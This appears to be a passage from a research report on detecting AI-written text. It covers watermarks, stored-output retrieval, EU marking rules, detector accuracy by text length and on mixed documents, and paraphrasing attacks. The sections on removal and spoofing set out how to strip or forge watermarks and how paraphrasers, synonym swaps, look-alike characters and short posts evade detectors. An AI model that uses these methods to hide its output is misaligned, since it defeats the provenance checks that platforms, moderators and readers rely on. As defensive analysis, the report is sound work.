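Dathathri and colleagues tested whether watermarking affects quality, using nearly 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini, some watermarked and some not. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. In a smaller controlled study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. The live trial is good evidence that a provider can watermark a popular product without annoying its users, but it didn't measure how often the watermark survives once people copy, shorten or rewrite the text.

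### Searching stored outputs

In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval detection, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The provider stores every output in a database. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider finds the stored output closest to it in meaning and flags the text if the similarity is above a threshold. Paraphrasing replaces words but keeps most of the meaning, so it harms this search less than it harms a watermark.

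The larger the database, the more likely a human text is to resemble something in it by chance. If an unrelated text had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any given stored output, and the chances were independent, it would have a 63% chance of matching at least one of a billion outputs. To keep false matches rare, the provider has to raise the similarity threshold as the database grows, and then misses more paraphrased text. Krishna and colleagues tested up to 15 million stored outputs, but a popular chatbot can produce far more. Short, conventional messages are especially hard to attribute, because many people and chatbots write nearly the same thing.

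Retrieval also seriously threatens users' privacy. The provider must keep text that users may want deleted, such as letters about an illness or a divorce, and a security breach could expose all of it. The search can also reveal what users wrote, since anyone allowed to use it can submit a guess about another user's text and see whether it matches. The provider can reduce this risk by answering only yes or no and limiting the number of searches.

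Against a misinformation campaign, stored outputs have one advantage over a watermark. If the provider also records which account requested each output, a match can lead to that account and everything else it generated. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise providers not to process information about a text's creator for marking and detection.

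### Whether every watermark can be removed

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that strong watermarks are impossible. A watermark is strong if an attacker with realistic computing power can't remove it without making the text much worse. Their proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt and can make small random changes that often preserve quality. It also assumes that a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to almost any other.

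The attacker changes a short stretch of the text, keeps the change if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats. After enough rounds, the result is close to a random choice from all the good answers and has almost no connection to the original text. The watermark test must rarely flag text produced without the key, or it would accuse too many people. Suppose it flags any given text under at most a share *ε* of the possible keys. If the distribution of the attacker's final text is within total variation distance *η* of a distribution that doesn't depend on the key, the test flags the final text with probability at most *ε* + *η*.

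The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or any knowledge of how the watermark works. A model weaker than the one that wrote the text may be enough, because judging an answer and changing a phrase are easier than writing the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues used the attack to remove several published watermarks, including the green-list watermark.

The assumption about small changes is the easiest to doubt. Two articles built around different anecdotes may be equally good, but a version halfway between them could make no sense, so the attacker would never get from one to the other. A watermark in the choice of anecdote might then survive. This doesn't help a green list or SynthID-Text much, because their signal is in individual words that the attacker can replace without touching the anecdote. The quality judge can also make mistakes, and small losses in quality may add up over hundreds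 of changes. The theorem doesn't show that removal will require few resources, and it doesn't rule out watermarks that detect answers copied from a chatbot with few changes.

### Human text that carries a watermark

The opposite attack, called spoofing, makes human text carry a watermark. A campaign could use it to discredit a genuine news report as machine-written, or to blame a company for text its model never produced.

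Anyone who knows the green lists can spoof the watermark by choosing green words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a provider could publish its detection algorithm so that platforms can run it, but publishing the lists would also help spoofers. Keeping the lists secret is only a partial defence. Each list depends on the previous token, so an attacker can request a large amount of text and see which words appear unusually often after "the" or "of". Sadasivan and colleagues estimated green lists this way. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues automated the process and could imitate or remove several watermarks for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%.

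A provider can make the pattern harder to learn by having it depend on more of the preceding tokens, since there are far more four-token sequences than single tokens. But the watermark then becomes easier to damage. If the pattern depends on four preceding tokens, changing one token affects the test at up to five positions, compared with two for the simple green list.

Some spoofing requires no knowledge of the watermark's pattern. Inserting "not" into a watermarked sentence can reverse its meaning while leaving the rest of the watermark in place. A person can also have a watermarked model translate or rewrite a human text. If a reporter writes an article in Ukrainian and publishes Claude's English translation, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the reporting is entirely human. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* therefore treats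 a detected mark only as a sign that Claude may have processed the text.

### The EU's marking duty and the providers that mark text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 February 2027 as the date for the requirement that different providers' watermark detectors work together.

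According to the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, providers must both mark their outputs and make a means of detection available. They may choose any technique that is as effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover source code, very short outputs such as captions, edits that only correct grammar, or translations, although Claude marks translations anyway. Summaries need a mark, as do rewrites that change a text's style and meaning.

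Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which is voluntary. Those that don't sign it must show the authorities that their own measures are adequate. The Code requires watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields, and makes logging of outputs optional. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended this limit by arguing that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts. The limit is close to the 180 tokens at which a text with 65% green tokens reaches the threshold. But many social media posts are shorter, and pooling an account's posts doesn't help a tester if the provider left each of them unmarked.

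By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission's list. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A signature is a commitment and doesn't show that the signatory already watermarks its text.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that watermark text worldwide. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Only approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers, news media and independent researchers, can use Anthropic's text detector. At the end of July 2026, just before the duty took effect, OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance listed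 signed file metadata and a SynthID watermark for images, but no watermark for text.

### Campaigns that choose an unmarked model

SynthID-Text and the green list are each a step in the program that draws the tokens, so someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and runs it themselves can leave that step out. The first draft of the Code suggested that developers of open-weight models train a mark into the parameters, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act* summary. Such a mark would be harder to switch off, but a campaign could try to weaken it with further training or use a model released before the rules.

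The legal duty applies to complete AI systems, and a company that publishes only a model can sign the Code voluntarily. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish open-weight models, were not on the November list, and neither was xAI. They must still obey the Act when they offer a covered system in the EU. The law may also apply to a campaign that sets up its own system, but an organisation that is hiding its identity is unlikely to add a watermark.

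A campaign's choice of model limits what any watermark test can find. If a campaign writes a fifth of its posts with a watermarked model and the rest with an unmarked one, even a perfect test finds only a fifth of them. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the post. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 40% chance that a machine wrote a post, and that half of machine-written posts carry a detectable mark. Finding no mark lowers the chance only to 25%.

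Finding a mark is much stronger evidence. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts carry a watermark, and the test catches 98% of them at a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. It flags about 9,800 watermarked posts and 30 others, so 99.7% of its flags are correct. But most of the flagged posts could come from ordinary people who asked a chatbot to translate or tidy up their writing. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks but doesn't consider platforms responsible for marking content they only distribute. If linked accounts keep posting text with the same provider's mark, investigators can use the mark to identify which company to ask for help.

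## Experiments on text length

If a campaign uses a model without a watermark, the tester must rely on ordinary detectors, and many of the campaign's posts and comments will be short. In theory, the rate at which an ideal test misses machine-written text falls exponentially as the text gets longer. In experiments, zero-shot detectors usually need more text than a social media post contains. If the threshold stays the same when texts get shorter, one detector may flag far too many human writers, while another flags almost nothing.

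### Detection from 10 to 200 tokens

In November 2026 Janga and Zhan tested three zero-shot detectors on short passages. Their human texts were Wikipedia articles, news stories and Amazon reviews from before instruction-tuned models were publicly available. They gave the first sentence of each text to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and asked for a short passage on the same topic. They then cut the human and machine texts to the same lengths, from 10 to 200 tokens, and used conformal *p*-values to set a separate threshold for each length. The table gives the share of machine texts that each detector flagged at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

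| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, or about eight words, log-likelihood and log-rank are useless because they do no better than flagging one text in twenty at random, which would catch 5% of machine texts. Binoculars does better at every length, but at 50 tokens it still misses nearly four in five machine texts.

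The 59.1% figure somewhat overstates how well Binoculars performed. The actual false-positive rate in that test was 6.8%, and the mix of texts had changed. Few news stories were long enough, so news made up only 2.5% of the human texts at 200 tokens, compared with a third at shorter lengths. At 200 tokens, Binoculars detected 85% of machine-written reviews but only 42% of news and 34% of encyclopedia text. Weighting the three kinds equally lowers the average to about 54%.

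The generator can matter as much as the length. At 200 tokens, log-likelihood detected 61% of Llama's texts but only 12% of Mistral's, while Binoculars detected about 59% of each model's. The study covered English texts of up to 200 tokens from two small open models. It did not test commercial detectors or other trained classifiers.

Earlier experiments had shown that accuracy rises with length. In 2023 Chakraborty and colleagues had models such as GPT-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 continue news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. For two OpenAI detectors and a third, ZeroGPT, the AUROC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages got longer. Those curves are now out of date because the generators are several generations old.

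The same team estimated that the best possible AUROC would rise from 0.58 for a detector based on single words to 0.97 for one based on six-word sequences. This estimate is less convincing because most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample of 500 passages, so even two samples of human writing would appear to have almost nothing in common.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Using one threshold for texts of every length gives different false-positive rates at different lengths. Janga and Zhan derive the size of this effect for any detector whose score is an average over tokens. Suppose the token values in human-written text have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Neighbouring tokens provide overlapping evidence, so *n* tokens are equivalent to only *ρn* independent ones, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. The average then has standard deviation *σ*/√(*ρn*).

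The tester sets the threshold on texts of *n*₀ tokens. If scores follow a bell curve, the threshold must be *z* standard deviations above the human mean, where *z* is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1% and 1.64 for 5%:

threshold = *μ* + *z* · *σ*/√(*ρn*₀).

Scores of shorter texts are more spread out. Dividing the distance between the mean and the threshold by the new standard deviation, *σ*/√(*ρn*), gives *z*·√(*n*/*n*₀). Both *σ* and *ρ* cancel, so

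false-positive rate at *n* tokens = 1 − Φ( *z* · √(*n*/*n*₀) ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that is less than *x* standard deviations above its mean. At half the original length, 2.33 standard deviations become 1.64, and a false-positive rate of 1% becomes 5.0%. At a quarter of the length it is 12.2%. A short text has an extreme average more often, just as ten coin flips produce 70% heads more often than a thousand do.

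This formula assumes that the human mean stays the same at every length. If it changes from *μ*(*n*₀) to *μ*(*n*), the quantity inside Φ becomes

*z* · √(*n*/*n*₀) + √(*ρn*) · ( *μ*(*n*₀) − *μ*(*n*) ) / *σ*.

The extra term explains why real detectors drift in opposite directions. The next table shows the false-positive rates for thresholds set at 200 tokens with a nominal rate of 5%.

| Tokens | Formula with a stable mean | Binoculars | Log-likelihood |
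|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 21% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 12% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Binoculars gives human text an average score of 0.899 at every length, so the simple formula roughly applies. The scores don't quite have the spread it assumes. A bell curve fitted to the 10-token scores predicts 29%, almost exactly the measured rate. The figure for 100 tokens is higher than expected, possibly because the threshold came from a set of 200-token texts with hardly any news.

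The mean log-likelihood of human text does change with length, because GPT-2 has little context for predicting the first words of a passage and so assigns them lower probabilities. The mean was −3.46 over 200 tokens but −5.48 over the first ten, which correspond to perplexities of about 32 and 240. The threshold for 200 tokens was about −2.77. At 10 tokens the scores are three times as spread out, but their mean is so much lower that this threshold is 1.98 standard deviations above it, up from 1.64. That predicts a false-positive rate of about 2.5%, and the measured rate was even lower. For Binoculars, missing context probably raises both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so most of the effect cancels.

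Setting a separate threshold for each text length solves this problem. Across 300 random divisions of the data, the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector at every length. But each threshold has to cover a narrow range of lengths. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for everything from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human texts at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

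Correcting the threshold doesn't make up for the lack of evidence in a short text. In a simulation with a stable human mean, a threshold set at 200 tokens for a false-positive rate of 1% caught 52.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens, but it also flagged 29.5% of human texts. With the threshold corrected to give a 1% false-positive rate at 10 tokens, the test caught only 4.3% of machine texts.

### How much text is enough

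The same reasoning gives a minimum length. Let human and machine tokens have means *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ and standard deviations *σ*₀ and *σ*₁. A threshold that limits false positives to a share *α* is *z*ₐ standard deviations above the human mean. To miss at most a share *β* of machine texts, it must also be at least *z*ᵦ standard deviations below the machine mean:

*μ*₀ + *z*ₐ*σ*₀/√(*ρn*) ≤ *μ*₁ − *z*ᵦ*σ*₁/√(*ρn*).

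Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ (1/*ρ*) · ( ( *z*ₐ*σ*₀ + *z*ᵦ*σ*₁ ) / ( *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ ) )².

In the simulation, both standard deviations were 1, the means differed by 0.25 and *ρ* was 0.54. Catching 80% of machine texts with 1% false positives then requires ((2.33 + 0.84)/0.25)²/0.54 = 298 tokens. Allowing 5% false positives reduces this to about 184. Halving the difference between the means quadruples the required length, so a detector that gets little evidence from each token needs much longer texts at any threshold.

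Janga and Zhan estimate that detecting 80% of machine-written texts with real log-likelihood scores, at a false-positive rate of 5%, would take about 1,100 tokens, the length of a full news article. They extrapolate from 200 tokens and assume that the means and standard deviations stay constant, which they don't. The same calculation based on the 10-token scores gives about 6,000 tokens.

A tester could pool comments from one account by averaging their scores. However, each comment starts without context, and the average human and machine scores differ by only 0.13 at 10 tokens, compared with 0.46 at 200. If texts from the same source are independent, the tester would need about 600 comments of 10 tokens to match the accuracy of five or six passages of 200 tokens. Comments therefore give this detector much less evidence than an article with the same number of words.

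### Trained detectors on short passages

The best trained detectors need less text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found Pangram the most accurate of four detectors overall. The paper's separate test on passages under 50 words used about 160 human passages and about 160 from each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Pangram's false-positive rate did not exceed 2.5% in any genre. It missed at most 7% of machine-written reviews and blog posts from any model, while GPTZero missed up to 20%. The researchers left out OriginalityAI, a third commercial detector, because it rejected some of the passages as too short.

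These results are much better than those for Binoculars, but the samples were small. The published rates imply only nine news passages per model. Pangram missed two of the nine by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed four. Pangram flagged none of the human blog posts, but there were only about 58, so its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5%. The passages were also complete short texts such as reviews, which may contain more evidence than the opening words of a longer text.

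Other trained detectors have more trouble with short texts. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that every detector tested got worse as essays of about 300 words were shortened in steps to 50. A trained classifier based on the language model RoBERTa declined least but still performed poorly on the shortest texts. In the experiments of Pudasaini and colleagues, the human texts that classifiers wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those they accepted. The machine texts they missed were also about a quarter shorter than those they caught.

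Training can lead a classifier to mistake short human texts for machine-written ones. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) trained a classifier on Kazakh text. At its default threshold, it flagged 7.6% of full human passages, which were mostly between 120 and 320 words long, but 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words. In the collection, 18.5% of machine texts but only 0.5% of human texts had fewer than 120 words, so the classifier could learn to treat brevity as a sign of machine authorship. Adding even shorter texts from two more models raised the false-positive rate at 50 words to 82.2%.

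A threshold calibrated on separate human writing lowered the original classifier's false-positive rate to 1.0%. At that threshold, the classifier caught only 67.5% of 50-word machine texts, compared with 98.8% of full passages from the same models. Ozaman also trained a version on human texts cut to the typical lengths of machine texts, which roughly halved the false-positive rate at 50 words under the default threshold. The exact rates are uncertain because about a third of the human passages in a later audit were defective, for example cut off or written like a machine translation.

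The direction of the drift varies among trained detectors too. Ozaman tested two public English-trained detectors on the same Kazakh passages. When the human passages were shortened to 50 words, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 25.5% to 87.6%, while the other's fell from 81.4% to 14.2%. A tester can't predict the change from length alone and has to measure it for each detector.

### Documents that mix human and machine text

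A full article gives a detector plenty of evidence, but if a person wrote part of it and a machine wrote the rest, one score for the whole document can hide the machine-written part. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) built detectors for scientific papers. Their text-based version divides a passage into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, starting a new one every 256 tokens, and averages the scores. They use it on passages with a single source, where averaging is reasonable. But a 5,000-word essay would produce about 25 windows, and a machine-written section of 300 words would overlap at most four of them. Even with the highest possible score, those four would contribute only 16 percentage points to the average. For pages that mix human and machine writing, Huang and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate what fraction of the text is machine-written.

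Scoring every sentence separately avoids the averaging but makes each score very noisy. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, instead look for places where the scores change and stay changed. They score each sentence, for example with Fast-DetectGPT, and calculate for every possible boundary

*C* = √( *ab*/(*a* + *b*) ) · | average score before − average score after |,

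where *a* and *b* are the numbers of sentences before and after it. The square root reduces the value of a difference that depends on only a few sentences. Suppose eight sentences have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. *C* is 0.71 for a boundary in the middle, 0.55 one sentence earlier and 0.47 one sentence later.

The algorithm calculates *C* on many random stretches of the document. It picks the shortest stretch where *C* exceeds a threshold, marks the best boundary there and repeats the search on each side. It then scores each segment as a whole, sorts the segments into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as machine-written. A weighted version gives more influence to sentences with more reliable scores, which are usually the longer ones.

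Li and colleagues prove that the weighted algorithm can find the boundaries between human and machine-written segments if every segment contains enough text. The required length grows with the inverse square of the difference between average human and machine scores, as it does for a whole document. The error in placing a boundary follows the same rule, and in the worst case no method that uses the same scores can do better by more than a constant factor. The algorithm will therefore usually miss a single machine-written sentence in a human paragraph.

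The experiment tested the method on 300 human documents in which GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 or another model had rewritten a part, leaving one boundary between human and machine text. The error measure, WindowDiff, slides a window along the text and counts how often the method finds the wrong number of boundaries inside it, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Encyclopedia text | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
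| Each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Majority vote among neighbouring sentences | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Topic changes, ignoring authorship | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weighted change points | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Change-point detection did clearly better than scoring each sentence separately, which found about 12 too many boundaries per story on average. But a simple vote did equally well on news, and a method that does not use authorship did almost as well on stories. Weighting made almost no difference here, although it helped in another test where the units of text varied greatly in length.

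The labelling step is risky if the result could lead to an accusation. Once the algorithm has found a boundary, it compares the segments only with each other. If an article written entirely by a person switches from narrative to quoted legal text, the scores may change there, and the algorithm would label the higher-scoring part as machine-written.

A commercial detector can also give conflicting results for a document and its parts. The essayist Freddie deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes such a case from July 2026, after a reader had accused him of using AI in an essay that was about a year old. Pangram classified one section of about 300 words as 100% AI-written with high confidence, but classified the whole 5,000-word essay as 100% human-written, also with high confidence. When deBoer cut the section into smaller pieces, Pangram classified those as human-written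 too.

He says he wrote all of it without a language model, which outsiders can't verify. But at least one of the confident verdicts was wrong, whoever wrote the section. Pangram's percentage is the share of the text it classifies as AI-written, so if a machine had written a section of that length, the essay should have scored about 6%.

A verdict can reasonably change with context, since a suspicious passage is less suspicious among 4,700 words of clearly human prose by the same writer. But then the detector shouldn't have been so confident about the section alone. This dependence on context can also hide machine text. deBoer reports that he could get Pangram to classify machine text as human by placing it inside human text, and the reverse. This fits poorly with Pangram's explanation in *How does Pangram work?* that the detector begins to suspect AI writing when passages give conflicting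 evidence. His examples don't show how often such placement changes the verdict, and his test predates the report by Glickenhaus and colleagues on Pangram 4, which has better boundary detection.

The accuser in this case had singled out the section, which makes a false positive more likely. A detector that wrongly flags one 300-word passage in 10,000 would flag an average of one passage in a writer's archive of three million words. Someone who searches the archive for a flagged passage has a good chance of finding one even if the writer has never used AI.

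### When a detector should withhold a verdict

Janga and Zhan propose that a detector abstain at text lengths where it misses too much machine-written text. The tester chooses a minimum true-positive rate and estimates the actual rate at each length from machine-written examples. If even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below the minimum, the detector reports that there isn't enough text. Abstaining doesn't weaken the false-positive guarantee, because the decision depends on the text's length, not its score.

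With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors would abstain at every length tested. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars would give verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. With a minimum of 30%, all three would give verdicts at 200 tokens but abstain at shorter lengths.

The rule depends on having machine-written examples that resemble the campaign's text, and a defender rarely knows which model a campaign uses. At 200 tokens, log-likelihood would meet a minimum true-positive rate of 50% if the examples came from Llama, but would miss even a 30% minimum if they came from Mistral. The rule is also lenient, especially with few examples, because it uses the upper end of the interval and so allows verdicts when the true-positive rate only might be high enough. A cautious tester could require the lower end to reach the minimum.

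Companies use a simpler rule, a fixed minimum length. Masrour (2025) explains in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?* that Pangram requires at least 50 words because single words are weak evidence. In the company's data, "delve" was nearly 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing, yet anyone might use it. Pangram later announced that version 3.2 had lowered its minimum from 75 words to 50 and reduced the miss rate on short social media posts by 17%. A fixed minimum is easy to understand, but users can't tell from it how much less reliable a verdict is at 55 words than at 500. Ozaman recommends that detectors report the error rate for the text's length with every score.

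For comments of a sentence or two, a detector should normally abstain. At around 50 words, the best of the trained detectors may provide useful evidence, but the zero-shot detectors in these tests don't. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and each has 50 tokens. At the rates Janga and Zhan measured, and with false positives at exactly 5%, Binoculars would correctly flag 216 machine posts and wrongly flag 450 human ones. Abstaining avoids those 450 false flags, but it also lets a campaign escape detection by keeping its posts short. To find such a campaign, the defender has to examine groups of posts and the accounts behind them.

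A full article usually contains enough text to judge it as a whole, but judging one section takes as much evidence as judging a separate text of that length. Testing several sections also increases the chance of a false accusation. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human sections and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one section in about 6% of human articles with six sections. The tester can compensate with a stricter threshold for each section, but then needs longer sections to catch the same share of machine text.

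## Experiments on paraphrasing and editing

Even a text that is long enough to judge can escape a detector if someone rewords it. In 2023 researchers showed that automatic paraphrasing defeated most detectors of the time. Companies have since trained detectors on rewritten text and restored much of their ability to catch it. But in an August 2026 study, two leading detectors missed nearly all machine-rewritten abstracts that had gone through a commercial humanizer, a tool that makes machine text read as if a person wrote it. The same detectors often flagged abstracts that people had written and a model had then polished.

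### Why rewording changes the result

A detector scores the exact wording of a text, but the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model reports a road closure with sentence A 8% of the time and sentence B 1% of the time, while people use A 1% of the time and B 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio of model to human is 8 for A and 0.5 for B. If a second program replaces every A with B, readers get the same information, but the test now treats the sentence as weak evidence of a human writer.

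However, that test uses an outdated distribution. After the replacement, 9% of machine reports contain B, so the correct ratio for B is 9/2 = 4.5. A tester who has seen rewritten examples can correct for the rewriting, as long as the rewritten text still differs from human writing. If the rewriter used A and B exactly as often as people do, no test could use these sentences as evidence. Ponde and colleagues proved that repeated rewriting can approach this point under certain conditions, but experiments are needed to measure how close real tools come.

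A zero-shot detector can lose much of its evidence even if most words stay the same. In the earlier Fast-DetectGPT example, a 100-token text had an average surprise per token half a bit below the expected value, and it scored 6.0. If a rewriter replaces 30 of those tokens with words that average half a bit above the expected value, the total shortfall drops from 50 bits to 20, and the score drops to 2.4.

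Rewriting can also make detection easier. A campaign rewrites only its own texts, and the rewriter adds its own patterns, which may be further from human writing than the first model's. If a platform instead put every incoming text through the same rewriter, human and machine texts could only become more alike.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model and tested it on 300-token machine-written continuations of Wikipedia passages. The table gives the share of GPT-2 texts that each of four detectors caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

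| Detector | Original text | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

The team counted the meaning as preserved if a similarity score exceeded 0.76, the average for two human translations of the same passage. Different paragraphs from one book average only 0.09. Of the heavily paraphrased texts, 94% kept their meaning. Most of these detectors were weak even before paraphrasing. At this false-positive rate, DetectGPT detected none of the unparaphrased text from the larger GPT-3.5.

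Retrieval from a provider's stored outputs held up much better. It caught 97% of paraphrased book passages and 80% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages, again with 1% false positives. Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem limits detection based on whatever the tester observes, and a tester with access to the database observes more than the text alone. A close match with a stored output is strong evidence that the provider's model wrote the passage, even if the prose is indistinguishable from a person's. The retrieval results are therefore consistent with the theorem, although Krishna and colleagues argued that they contradict it.

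Sadasivan and colleagues tested the same two defences, watermarking and retrieval, against repeated paraphrasing, using passages of about 300 tokens. One paraphrase reduced the share of watermarked texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 99.3% to 81% or 55%, depending on the paraphrasing model, and repeated paraphrasing reduced it to 9.7%. Retrieval still found almost everything after one paraphrase, but its accuracy fell from 100% to below 60% after several. Each rewrite can shift the meaning a little, and the shifts add up. An early trained detector from OpenAI was more robust to a single, simpler paraphrase, which reduced its true-positive rate from 100% to about 92%.

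SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in Gemini, appears to be more fragile than the green list. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) watermarked 200-token texts with SynthID-Text and paraphrased them once. At a false-positive rate of 5%, detection fell from 87.6% to 5.4%, which is no better than guessing. The shorter texts probably contributed to this drop, as did SynthID-Text's dependence on several preceding tokens, which makes it easier to damage.

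In Sadasivan and colleagues' study, paid online workers rated repeatedly paraphrased texts on a scale from 1 to 5. For one paraphrasing model, 70% of the texts scored 4 or 5 for preserving the content and 89% for grammar and quality. For another, the figures were 83% and 88%. A score of 4 meant minor damage, and only 35% of the ratings were perfect. In a separate test, a language model answered 95.5–97% of questions correctly from the paraphrased passages, compared with 97% from the originals. The people running a campaign could probably accept such losses in social media posts, but might want to correct a news article by hand.

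### Effects by type of alteration

These studies used a few detectors and mostly one kind of change. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared many more of both. They took about 2,000 human documents from each of eight kinds of writing, including news, Reddit posts, recipes and poetry, and had 11 models write counterparts. They then altered the machine texts in 11 ways, without checking the results against any detector, and kept the changes sparse enough to be inconspicuous. Including all variants, the collection contains more than six million texts.

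The team ran 12 detectors and set each one's threshold to flag 5% of human texts. The table gives the share of machine texts that each of six detectors caught.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Misspellings | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 39.5% | 21.3% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 59.3% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% | 59.8% | 24.3% |
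| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 78.0% | 37.7% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 78.6% | 9.3% |

No alteration reduced every detector's accuracy by a similar amount. Replacing letters with look-alikes, such as a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one, left Originality unable to detect most machine-written text but barely affected GPTZero. Paraphrasing made two detectors more accurate. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the older RoBERTa detector improved because the paraphrasing model was trained on much the same data as GPT-2, so the paraphrases resembled the detector's training texts.

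Binoculars was unaffected by paraphrasing but lost 36 percentage points when words were replaced with synonyms. This is probably because a paraphrasing model builds whole sentences from words to which it assigns high probability, whereas a synonym swap puts single words into sentences built around others, and the language models that Binoculars uses for scoring assign those words low probability. RADAR, which was trained against a paraphrasing model, started lower but lost less than four points under either change.

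Differences in the model and sampling rule caused more errors than rewriting did. On unaltered news articles, Binoculars detected every text generated by GPT-4 under one sampling rule but only 0.1% of those generated by Mistral under another.

More recent work confirms that rewriting can make machine-written text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small language model to rewrite ChatGPT answers. Light rewriting had this effect because the small model added its own patterns. Heavier rewriting lowered the detection scores, but mostly into the uncertain region around the threshold rather than the range of human texts. A tester who can choose the threshold could still catch many of these texts.

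### Training detectors on rewritten text

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested whether training helps detectors catch rewritten text. Nine teams built detectors for RAID with access to its training texts and the code for the alterations. The two best teams caught 97.7% of machine-written texts across all the alterations at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 71.3% for Binoculars. On paraphrased texts, their leading entries caught about 92%, and another entry from one of the teams caught 96.3%.

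Many detectors could undo simple alterations by cleaning up the text before scoring it, for example by removing invisible characters. Cleaning can't restore the original wording of a paraphrase, so the detector has to learn what paraphrased text looks like. Across all entries, the average detection rate was 61% for both paraphrases and synonyms. For *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a more recent trained detector, cleaning the text also largely neutralised surface changes, but changes to the wording remained difficult.

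The competition results are probably higher than a defender should expect. The teams knew every generator and type of alteration in advance, and the collection contains accidental clues. For example, all the machine-written recipes had numbered steps and none of the human ones did. When the organisers removed the worst of these clues, the accuracy of a classifier they had trained fell from 92.7% to 89.7%.

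In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero, who all worked at Pangram Labs, examined 19 commercial humanizers and paraphrasing tools and trained a detector on output from those that produced the best writing. They ran both human and machine texts through the tools and kept the original labels, so a human text still counted as human afterwards. This discouraged the detector from flagging a text only because it showed traces of a tool. The table shows detection rates on student essays at a false-positive rate of 5%.

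| Detector | Machine text | Humanized machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% |
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% |
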